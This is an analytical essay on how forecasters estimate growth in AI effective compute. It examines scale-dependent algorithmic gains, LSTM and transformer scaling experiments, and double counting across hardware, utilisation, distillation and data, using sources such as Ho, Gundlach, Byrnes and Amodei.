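Suppose that the loss has a floor which no amount of compute can remove, and that the floor is the same for an old method and a new one. Call the part of the loss above the floor the error. With each method, the error falls as some power of the compute C:

old method: error = a × C^(−α)

new method: error = b × C^(−β)

The constants a and b set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how steeply it falls. A laboratory now trains a model with the new method and C FLOP. Its effective compute is the amount X with which the old method would have reached the same error:

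a × X^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

Solving for X gives

effective compute = X = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to rise to match the new one:

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. The curves are then parallel on a logarithmic graph, and multiplying physical compute by a single number is correct at every scale. If β is larger than α, the new method's gain grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

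If β/α = 1.35, each ten-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.35, or 2.2. When compute grows 4× a year, the gain grows by 4^0.35, or 1.6×, a year, even though nobody has invented anything since the switch to the new method. If compute grows only 1.5× a year, the apparent algorithmic gain falls to 1.15× a year. The table gives this apparent yearly gain for several values of β/α.

| β/α | Compute grows 1.5× a year | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 5× a year |
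|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96× | 0.87× | 0.85× |
| 1 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 1.2 | 1.08× | 1.32× | 1.38× |
| 1.35 | 1.15× | 1.62× | 1.76× |
| 1.5 | 1.22× | 2× | 2.24× |

For any ratio above 1, part of the "algorithmic" factor comes from growth in compute. (In the top row, the new method scales worse than the old one, so its advantage shrinks every year and eventually becomes a disadvantage.) The multiplication still gives the right total for a past year if both factors come from the same scale and the same reference algorithm. It fails when someone estimates an algorithmic rate in one period, treats it as a fact about research, and applies it to a period in which compute grows at a different speed.

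If compute grows by a constant factor each year, so does any power of compute, so a gain that depends on scale looks the same in historical data as a steady stream of inventions. Ho and colleagues tried an equation in which algorithms progress only because the exponents change from year to year, and it predicted held-out models about as badly as equations with no algorithmic progress. When they allowed for both changing exponents and a constant yearly multiplier, the multiplier accounted for most of the estimated progress.

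This is evidence for the usual assumption, but not strong evidence. A change of architecture is abrupt, so a gradual trend over time would describe it poorly. Another of their equations, which gave transformers separate exponents, predicted only slightly less well than the preferred one. About 80% of the models with known compute also lay between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which two quite different published scaling laws have similar slopes. Separating the two explanations requires training old and new methods side by side at several scales.

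### Looking for the gain piece by piece

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised November 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used small models to try to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies.

The researchers started with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They built a small modern transformer, replaced one of its improvements with the older technique, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements were small, and none raised efficiency by a factor of 4. Moving the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, from after each layer to before it raised efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, a more elaborate rule for adjusting the weights, raised it by a factor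 of 1.67. The choice between three common schedules for the size of those adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The gains also did not multiply. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7× improvement in efficiency, but the changes together produced 7.9×. For the changes that researchers have made to the transformer since 2017, the prediction was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. Presumably some of the improvements solve the same problem, so a developer who has adopted one gets less from the next. Whatever the reason, a forecaster can't calculate the algorithmic factor by multiplying the published gains of individual improvements.

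A separate experiment found a similar shortfall. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a gain of 12× and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×. The product of these gains is 44×, but the newest data and the newest recipe together gave only about 15×, or 1.57× a year.

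Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of progress as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Both results can be right, since effects on scores can add even when compute savings don't multiply. With better data alone, a model reaches the 2019 score with about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 10¹⁹. At that smaller scale, switching to the newest recipe reduces the compute needed by only another factor of 1.25. A recipe whose benefits grow with scale would produce this pattern, although benchmark noise may account for some of it.

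Gundlach and colleagues then tested for scale-dependence by training transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) at eight sizes each. The LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward, was the leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. The researchers fitted a power law relating error to compute and found an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, a ratio of 1.39. At those exponents, halving the error takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3× at around 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at around 3 × 10¹⁶.

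Most other changes had little effect on the slope. A transformer with 2017 techniques scaled almost as well as a modern one, and so did a transformer trained without AdamW. The other big exception was a change in how developers divide training compute between model size and the amount of text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law implied that both should grow about equally.

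This correction gave almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two recommendations nearly coincide. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the gain was about 3× at 10²² FLOP and 7× at 10²³. Using the same two scaling laws, Ho and colleagues had found smaller gains, ranging from 1.75× for a model the size of GPT-2 to 4× for Google's much larger PaLM. The formula from Gundlach and colleagues is not a simple power of compute, so gains can depend on scale even when the exponent does not change.

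When the individual gains are extrapolated to the largest training runs, they multiply to a total of 3,360×. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction contribute a factor of about 1,270, or 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and better data and many small improvements are the obvious candidates for the difference.

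Ho and colleagues used the usual statistical approach, estimating the transformer's gain by assuming that it lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. They got 6.6× for a training run of 10²² FLOP and 7.2× for one of 10²⁵, with a 95% interval for the latter from 3.3× to 45.7×. An equation of this form allows the gain to grow only slightly with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' first version, which allowed more growth, put the gain at 91× for the largest runs of 2017 and above 700× for those of 2023.

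Their results also imply that progress was slower for anyone who didn't scale up. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought calculates the difference from the first version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, the total gain over an LSTM reached 21,400× for a developer who kept up with the largest training runs, but only 155× for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 3.5× a year compared with 1.9×. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the slower figure too.

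### The same models, improving by 63% a year or not at all

Once gains depend on scale, the choice of reference algorithm affects the growth rate as well as the level. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The models all have the same design, but their compute grows 4.2× a year, a rate taken from historical data. The algorithmic efficiency of the series rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It stays at 2×, a growth rate of 0%, when measured against ordinary "dense" transformers, which use the whole network on every piece of text.

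The growth rate of zero against dense transformers depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being constant, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier literature and did not test. Forethought cites two later studies that contradict this assumption. One put the gain at 7× for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× for 10²⁰, and both found that it keeps rising with compute. So the growth rate is probably above zero. This weakens the example, but the argument still holds. If the first model in the series is the reference, the later models show no algorithmic progress, whatever the exponents are, because they use the same method.

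Both figures are correct, but one is in LSTM-equivalent FLOP and the other is in transformer-equivalent FLOP, and the gap between these units widens as compute grows. The next table applies the fitted exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 to a transformer whose compute grows 4× a year.

| Reference algorithm | Physical compute | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute | Fall in error a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
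| LSTM | 4× | 1.71× | 6.85× | 12% |
| Transformer | 4× | 1× | 4× | 12% |

Effective compute grows much faster in the first row, but the models improve equally fast in both because they are the same models. An LSTM improves less with each additional FLOP, so it takes more LSTM-equivalent FLOP to describe the same improvement. A forecaster may use either row throughout, but it is a mistake to measure growth in effective compute against an old algorithm and then use a new algorithm's scaling behaviour to predict the results. Putting 6.85× into the transformer's scaling law, for example, gives a predicted fall in error of 16% a year instead of 12%. Over ten years, this is equivalent to overstating compute by a factor of about 200.

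This mistake is easy to make because historical estimates of algorithmic progress go back to LSTMs and earlier designs, while estimates of how much more effective compute a future system needs usually start from the models available when the estimate is made.

An older reference also makes progress look faster. Suppose two successive methods each have an exponent 1.35 times that of the method before. The newest method's exponent is then 1.35², or 1.82, times the oldest's. If compute grows 4× a year, the apparent gain over the oldest method is 4^0.82, or about 3.1× a year. That is close to the rate many forecasters use, though in this made-up case no research happens after the second switch. For the same models, the apparent gain would be 1.6× a year over the middle method, and there would be no gain over the newest.

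### How much weight can the small experiments bear?

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM 11 million, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In the February essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that the LSTM results stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP while the conclusions reach as far as 10²³, and calls this "heroically extrapolating". A small error in the slope grows over that range. For example, if the true ratio of the exponents is 1.35 rather than 1.39, the estimated gain after six orders of magnitude is too high by a factor of 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, a range that includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000×.

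The comparison also depends on training the LSTM well. In one test, turning off dropout (a technique that disables random parts of a network during training) lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Using Gundlach and colleagues' loss floor of 1.9 and exponent of 0.067, an eight-fold increase in compute would lower the loss by about as much. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better way to train LSTMs may exist, and it could narrow the gap or change its slope. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, but take some reassurance from the agreement between their transformer exponent and one from an independent study using the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into units for the model. That agreement supports only the transformer exponent, and the ratio also depends on the LSTM exponent.

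They also ran no experiments on data and didn't study post-training, which are two of the largest sources of recent progress. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, also works better at larger scales. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving earlier than large ones. But nobody has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from this training changes with scale.

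Algorithmic progress continued during the year, mentioned earlier, when training compute grew little, which counts against explaining everything by scale. If most algorithmic progress came from increasing the compute behind a few old inventions, it should have almost stopped that year. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily, but gives some weight to both explanations overall.

The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the equal-exponent condition fails than of the size of the failure. Transformers and LSTMs have different slopes within the range the researchers tested, so showing that the condition fails requires no extrapolation. Ho and colleagues had also warned that some gains depend on scale, and earlier researchers had found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small enough scales, which can't happen if the gain from switching to transformers is a constant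 greater than one. The figures of 3,360× and 63% a year are much less certain.

### Do gains from different years accumulate?

Even if every yearly estimate were correct, multiplying ten of them together may also be wrong because the gains may not all apply to the same model. Improvements in chips compound because a FLOP is the same thing in every year. A chip bought in 2026 can perform any calculation that a chip bought in 2016 could, so a buyer today benefits from all ten years of falling prices. Algorithmic gains come from a different method each year, and researchers measure each one on the models and tests of its time. Similarly, if a printer doubles the speed of a different press in each of three years, no single press runs eight times as fast.

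An algorithmic gain can disappear in two ways. One is that models may become too large to benefit from it. Filtering, the removal of low-quality text from the training data, is a good candidate. It helps small models, which have little capacity to waste, but Forethought cites a study that found the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until training on unfiltered text works best. Patel and Han plausibly attribute this to large models needing so much text that a strict filter would force them to reread the same pages dozens of times. Ho and colleagues suggest that particular tokenizers and training settings may also become obsolete.

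The tasks that developers care about may also change. Most of the historical estimates are based on how well a model predicts ordinary text. If developers now care about long programming tasks, and models learn the relevant skills mainly through reinforcement learning, then a technique that cut the compute needed for text prediction to a third in 2018 may help a 2026 model much less. The gain would still apply to text prediction, but it would then contribute less than a full factor of three to a forecast about programming tasks.

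A defender of multiplying the rates can reply that the most important improvements have lasted. Developers still use transformers, and both the transformer and the Chinchilla correction became more valuable as compute grew. For these improvements, multiplying gains measured at the small scales of earlier years would understate progress. Gains have also been measured directly against fixed targets. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tracked how much compute later models, released up to 2023, needed to match three older ones at predicting the same collection of text. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (a gain of 4.1× a year), every 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher (3.3×) and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM (1.7×). The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, described earlier, found gains of 2× to 5× a year on one exam over five years. Rates like these could not last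 for several years if successive gains did not build on each other at all.

These observations answer part of the objection by showing that gains accumulate for a few years when the target stays fixed at a level some model has already reached. But a forecast of effective compute concerns the largest models, on whatever tasks matter at the time, and the closest available comparisons show smaller gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, replacing the 2017 transformer with a modern one gained only 1.33× at small scale. Multiplying this by 2× for a mixture of experts and 7× for the Chinchilla correction at 10²³ FLOP gives about 19×, or 1.4× to 1.5× a year from 2017 to 2025. This estimate is rough, and Forethought's figures for mixtures of experts would raise it. Even so, unless it omits a large improvement in model design, the rest of a rate like 3× or 10× a year has to come from data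 and post-training, where it is hardest to know whether a gain will carry over to the next generation.

The objection therefore matters little for a forecast of one or two years, since developers will still be using most of today's methods on similar tasks and at similar scales. It becomes serious over a decade. Taken literally, ten years of progress at 3× a year implies that a developer in 2036 could use 10²¹ FLOP, a modest amount even now, to train a model as good as one that needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Ho and colleagues say their work provides no compelling evidence that modern methods can make extremely small models perform like much larger ones, now or in the future.

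## Are some improvements counted twice?

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each improvement is counted in only one of them. If engineers cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.5 and a forecaster counts that gain under both hardware and algorithms, the product rises 2.25-fold instead of 1.5-fold. This mistake is easy to make because chip designers and programmers often produce a gain together, and both groups can reasonably report all of it.

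### Shorter numbers

A chip can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The H100, for example, is rated at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. But 8-bit numbers are rounded more coarsely, which can spoil a training run, so researchers first have to work out which parts of a network tolerate the rounding.

Suppose a company buys its first chips with 8-bit arithmetic for the same price as its old ones, and its researchers find a way to train in the new format without losing quality. Training now costs half as much. The data sheet shows a 2× gain in price-performance, and the researchers report a 2× gain from their new method. Multiplying the two gives 4×, which is twice the actual gain.

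The real gain from lower-precision numbers can be far below the rated gain. Contributors to nanochat, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, try to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible on eight H100s. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, switching most of the network to 8-bit numbers in February 2026 cut training time by only 4.3%, from 3.04 to 2.91 hours, partly because each training step became slightly less effective.

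The product can also omit a gain. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for price-performance excludes the gain from using shorter numbers. An algorithmic factor measured in FLOP excludes it too, since the number of operations stays the same. A forecaster who multiplies these two factors leaves out whatever developers save by shortening their numbers.

### Utilisation and its ceiling

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines that Anthropic runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more. The larger cluster spends more time moving data between chips, and utilisation falls to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilisation back to 60%.

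Suppose a company doubles its chips but utilisation falls by a third, so it performs only 1.33 times as many operations as before. Its engineers then restore utilisation, a real 1.5× improvement that brings operations to twice the original number. A forecaster who multiplies the 2× increase in chips by the 1.5× repair gets 3× instead of 2×, because the chip count left out the loss that the engineers reversed.

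A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published utilisation figures, including 30% for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Engineers presumably worked hard to keep utilisation that high as clusters grew, but little of their work would appear as a trend in these figures.

Byrnes also argues that this kind of optimisation cannot keep compounding. Improving a hasty first implementation might make training 20 times faster, and a further threefold gain might remain many months later. But if the chips and training method stay fixed, the gains must end, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot be shorter than one bit. If training starts at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, and halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, the limit is 2.5 × 16 = 40×. Even if one-bit training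 worked perfectly, progress at 4× a year would reach that limit in less than three years. New chips raise the limit, but their higher rated speed is already counted in the hardware factor.

Another competition offers some support for this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to train a small model to a fixed loss on eight H100s, and between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that nearly all of this came from needing fewer operations, and only about 1.1× from running them faster. The starting code was already well optimised, so there was little left to gain. (The estimate is rough, as Gundlach had AI tools reconstruct the operation counts.)

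Optimisation may matter more than these small gains suggest. Both Gundlach and Patel and Han argue that much of it makes larger training runs possible, and without it the extra chips might be of little use. If so, the benefit already shows up in the growth of physical compute, and multiplying by it would still count it twice.

### Compute and money spent before the training run

Counting only the compute used to train a distilled model overstates the saving, because its larger teacher model had to be trained first. Ho's February essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT and needed 3% of its training compute. That looks like a 33-fold saving, but the developers needed BERT first, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation saves compute overall only when several models share a teacher. Ten such students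 and their teacher would take 130% of BERT's compute, or 13% per student, an almost eight-fold saving.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared distillation with ordinary training for student models of different sizes. Distillation often took less compute when the comparison excluded the teacher. When it included the compute for pre-training the teacher, ordinary training took less at every size.

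Distillation matters most for catch-up progress. The largest model of its day has no larger model to learn from, so a forecaster can't assume the savings seen in small models will carry over to it. Developers can still train a new model on answers that an earlier one produced after long reasoning, but the compute used to produce those answers should be counted in the total. Distillation probably doesn't explain all the high estimates of algorithmic progress, since Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast rates.

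Filtering text also takes compute. In January 2026, nanochat matched GPT-2 with about 24 H100-hours of training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the collection's makers had a large language model grade 460,000 pages, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and ran the classifier over 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The last step alone took 6,000 H100-hours, about 250 times as many as nanochat's training run. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy assumes for an H100, that step would cost $18,000. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat's model cost $73. If Karpathy had paid for the filtering himself, the cost would have fallen 2.4-fold rather than 600-fold.

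Many developers share the dataset, so it would be unfair to count all the compute used to make it toward one small run. Leaving that compute out makes a trivial difference for a large developer, because a cluster of 10,000 chips performs 6,000 chip-hours of work in 36 minutes.

Developers also buy data from people. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from the large AI laboratories. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million on problems and worked solutions written by experts, and this cuts the computing it needs to reach some test score from $200 million to $100 million. Its efficiency measured in FLOP has doubled, but its total cost has fallen only 1.33-fold, from $200 million to $150 million.

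If the forecaster's spending factor covers the laboratory's whole budget, spending on data is counted twice, as money and as efficiency. If it covers only chips, spending on data is counted only as efficiency. The total may then be right for past years, but part of the algorithmic factor comes from growth in data spending and will slow when that growth slows. Millidge guesses that spending on data is growing 3× to 4× a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but doesn't have the figures to prove it.

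### Amodei's four-fold estimate

Byrnes's main target is an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei describes improvements as "compute multipliers". A 2× multiplier lets a developer reach a given coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. A 2020 paper by his team put the combined gain at 1.68× a year, a figure he says left out "efficiency and hardware". He guesses that the 2025 rate is about 4× a year.

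Algorithmic gains of 4× a year compound to about 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds absurd. Even allowing for slower progress in earlier years, Byrnes thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000×. Byrnes estimates that changes to architectures and training rules since the transformer contributed less than 10× from 2018 to early 2026, which leaves a factor of more than 300 to explain. Better data and methods for handling longer texts might explain some of it. If hardware-specific optimisation supplied much of the rest, it would soon have reached its limit. Byrnes therefore suspects that Amodei counts fixes for poor hardware utilisation and newly usable number formats as algorithmic gains, although the growth of compute already includes them.

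Several commenters replied that Amodei was guessing the current rate and never said it had held for seven years. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68× a year in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the gain over those five years was about 120×, compared with about 1,000× at a constant 4×. Byrnes answers that the easiest improvements should have come first, so it would be surprising if progress had been much slower in the earlier years. But Byrnes also supports the 3,000× figure by multiplying the gains from individual improvements, and the ablation experiments found that such gains overlap.

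Amodei's own definition provides a better reply. He measures multipliers in dollars, counts more efficient use of the hardware among them, and adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. Later in the essay he calls the 4× a "cost curve decrease". On this reading, the 4× already includes cheaper chips, and Amodei has counted nothing twice. Anyone who treats it as purely algorithmic and multiplies it by gains in price-performance would count cheaper chips twice.

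Dividing 4 by the 1.49× improvement in chips leaves 2.7× a year for everything else, which happens to equal Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Multiplying chips, spending and everything else (1.49 × 2.5 × 2.7) gives growth in effective compute of 10× a year. A forecaster who multiplies 4 × 1.49 × 2.5 counts the chip improvement twice and gets 15× a year, which makes the total 7 times too high after five years and 54 times after ten.

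Amodei's wording doesn't settle which reading is right. He has seen the results of training runs that outsiders can only guess at, while Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. The warning about using the number applies either way.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes tests this account on the falling cost of GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI trained its largest version on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, reports passing GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the gain among them. Byrnes suggests this division:

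| Source of the saving | Gain over 7 years | Gain a year | Share (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× | 25% |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 2.49× | 100% |

Only the total comes from a measurement. The hardware figure compounds Epoch AI's older estimate of 30% a year, and the other three figures are guesses that bring the product to 600.

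Rated speeds and prices allow a partial check. Using 16-bit numbers, one dollar bought at most 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations on a TPU v3 in 2019 and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ on an H100 in 2026. That is a 6.3-fold improvement, close to Byrnes's 6×. Karpathy's run performed 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which implies 50% utilisation. The remaining saving of about 94× comes from higher utilisation and fewer operations, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many operations training GPT-2 took.

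| Operations to train GPT-2 | Utilisation in 2019 | Gain from utilisation | Gain from fewer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²¹ (the estimate in *Situational Awareness*) | 49% | 1× | 92× |
| 1.6 × 10²¹ (implied by Byrnes's division) | 20% | 2.5× | 37× |
| 9 × 10²⁰ (Gundlach's assumption) | 11% | 4.5× | 21× |

If the first row is right, OpenAI was already using its chips as efficiently as Karpathy did seven years later. Learning algorithms and data would then have saved more than twice as much as Byrnes thinks.

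Gundlach breaks down an earlier fall in cost, from about $50,000 to the $672 Karpathy spent on a replication in 2024. Hardware accounts for about 10×, and better data and less rereading of the same text account for 3×, which leaves about 2.5× for utilisation (Gundlach writes 2.25×). But the hardware figure uses the H100's rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, while Karpathy trained with 16-bit numbers, for which the rating is 989 trillion. Correcting for this lowers the hardware gain to 5.5× and raises the remainder to 4.5×, without changing the total.

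The yearly rate of "algorithmic progress" depends just as much on what a forecaster puts under that heading. Using Byrnes's division:

| Gains counted as algorithmic | Over 7 years | A year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Learning algorithms and optimisation | 12.5× | 1.43× |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40× | 1.69× |
| Learning algorithms, optimisation and data | 100× | 1.93× |
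| The whole fall in cost | 600× | 2.49× |

Any of these rates can be used if the other factors cover all the remaining gains and nothing else. Multiplying the last row by the 6× for hardware gives 3,600×, or 3.2× a year. Counting only the optimisation twice gives 1,500×, or 2.8× a year.

Published figures for GPT-2 differ in much the same way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that Whitfill and Gundlach agree on a yearly gain of 1.6× to 1.7× in FLOP efficiency but report overall improvements of 707× and about 75×, respectively. Whitfill's figure is the gain in speed on fixed hardware and includes the switch to 16-bit numbers. Gundlach's is a fall in cost, apparently the one from $50,000 to $672, so it includes cheaper chips but only runs to 2024. The two figures are therefore not interchangeable in a three-factor product.

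### How much of the gain is data?

Data is the largest item in Byrnes's breakdown, and Millidge thinks it accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Millidge's best example is Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Its architecture and training setup are nearly identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it performs vastly better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to more training data and a closer match between that data and the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge bases this argument on experience in the field, without detailed measurements, and suggested testing it by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data at a fixed budget.

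Patel and Han's experiment, described earlier, was of this kind, and better data brought a larger gain than better recipes (12× against 3.7×). In *nanochat*, too, a change of dataset brought a much larger gain than 8-bit numbers did. Its record table shows that the change, made in March 2026, cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.76 hours to 2.02. But Karpathy had already tried several other well-known datasets, and each had made the results worse.

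Gundlach is less convinced and thinks much of the gain comes from using data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while newer runs usually use each page once and choose a model size better suited to the amount of text. If OpenAI had collected more text in 2019 and known how much to use, it could have saved a lot of compute without improving the quality of the text. Gundlach guesses that better data quality alone accounts for a gain of 2× to 4×.

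The benefit of better data also depends on the test. Patel and Han found that training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, gave worse results than training on an older collection of pages linked from Reddit. Their tests are in ordinary English, so they may not measure much of what the Pile adds.

Better training data probably explains little of the most widely used estimate, Ho and colleagues' 2.7× a year. That estimate is based on how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out that better data helps only slightly with that. Data has far more influence on estimates based on benchmark scores. A forecaster could therefore multiply the 2.7× by a separate factor for data with little overlap, but doing the same with Ho's 10×, which already includes data, would count it twice.

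Commenters on Byrnes's post disagreed about how to separate data improvements from algorithmic ones, since a program that filters web pages is itself an algorithm. The combined growth rate is the same either way, but a forecaster who extrapolates it needs to know what the gains depend on. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text forever just by selecting from it more carefully.

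### Rules for counting each gain once

A forecaster can avoid these errors with a few conventions:

- Measure the algorithmic gain in FLOP and multiply it by price-performance, or measure it in dollars and leave price-performance out.
- Rate every chip at the number format that developers actually train with, and enter the benefit of a shorter format under hardware only.
- Record utilisation at the start and end of the period. Ignore the repairs in between.
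- Add the compute used for teachers, synthetic data and filtering to the cost of training, divided among the models that share it.
- Enter purchased data as spending, and credit it as efficiency only to the extent that it lowers the total cost of reaching the same score.
- Check the product against a total that somebody has measured directly, such as the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2.

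The usual ten-fold calculation follows the first of these rules because Ho and colleagues counted operations, so their 2.7× excludes gains from faster chips and better utilisation. Forecasters double count when they replace that number with Amodei's 4×, or with a laboratory's own tally of compute multipliers, without changing the hardware factor.

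## Do hardware, spending and algorithms drive one another?

Multiplying the gains from hardware, spending and algorithms gives the correct past growth in effective compute, whatever caused those gains, as long as each is counted only once. Suppose a company's budget grew 2.5× last year, its chips improved 1.5× and its algorithms improved 3×. Its effective compute grew 11.25×, even if the larger budget paid for every experiment behind the better algorithms.

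Whether the factors drive one another matters when a forecaster changes one of them. If budgets stop growing, replacing the spending factor of 2.5 with 1 and keeping the other two factors gives growth of 4.5× a year. This assumes that researchers on a flat budget would discover as much as researchers whose budget more than doubles every year. If they would discover less, the algorithmic factor would fall too, and the forecast would be too high by a larger multiple each year.

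### What cheaper AI does to budgets

Better algorithms make AI cheaper, and a lower price can raise or lower total spending. After DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption. An Epoch AI essay also concludes that spending will probably rise, but it doesn't treat the paradox as proof, because more efficient use of water has often raised consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs.

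According to the essay, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else, written σ. This measures how strongly buyers shift towards AI from other goods, and from human labour, when AI becomes relatively cheaper. If σ is constant, the textbook formula is

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else = constant × (price of AI ÷ price of everything else)^(1 − σ)

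When AI becomes three times cheaper, relative spending on it changes by a factor of 3^(σ − 1). If chip prices stay the same, purchases of physical compute change by roughly that factor too.

| σ | Spending on AI | Effective compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58× | 1.7× |
| 1 | 1× | 3× |
| 1.5 | 1.7× | 5.2× |
| 2 | 3× | 9× |

Buyers get more effective compute in every row, but they spend more on it only if σ is above 1. Economists call AI a gross substitute for other goods when σ is above 1 and a gross complement when it is below 1.

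The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of US output rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell to about 0.6% by the time Epoch AI published the essay. According to the essay, this pattern suggests that computing was a gross substitute at first and became a complement once most buyers had what they needed. For example, a second mobile phone adds little for someone who can use only one at a time.

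For AI, the essay gives two reasons to expect a σ above 1. First, better algorithms make the largest training runs more worthwhile, because the same budget buys a more capable model. Distillation is an exception, since it mostly helps developers match existing models. Second, cheaper AI can take over work that people do. The author points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousand-fold while algorithms improved rapidly. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but it doesn't measure σ, because investors may have had other reasons to spend more.

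The growth rates in the ten-fold calculation give a rough upper limit on σ. Chips and algorithms together make AI 4.5 times cheaper each year, while spending grows 2.5×. If falling prices caused all of the growth in spending, then 4.5^(σ − 1) = 2.5, and σ is about 1.6. If algorithmic progress stopped and σ stayed the same, spending would grow only 1.5^0.6, or 1.3×, a year, and effective compute would grow 1.9×. A forecaster who treated the factors as independent would expect effective compute to grow 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75× a year.

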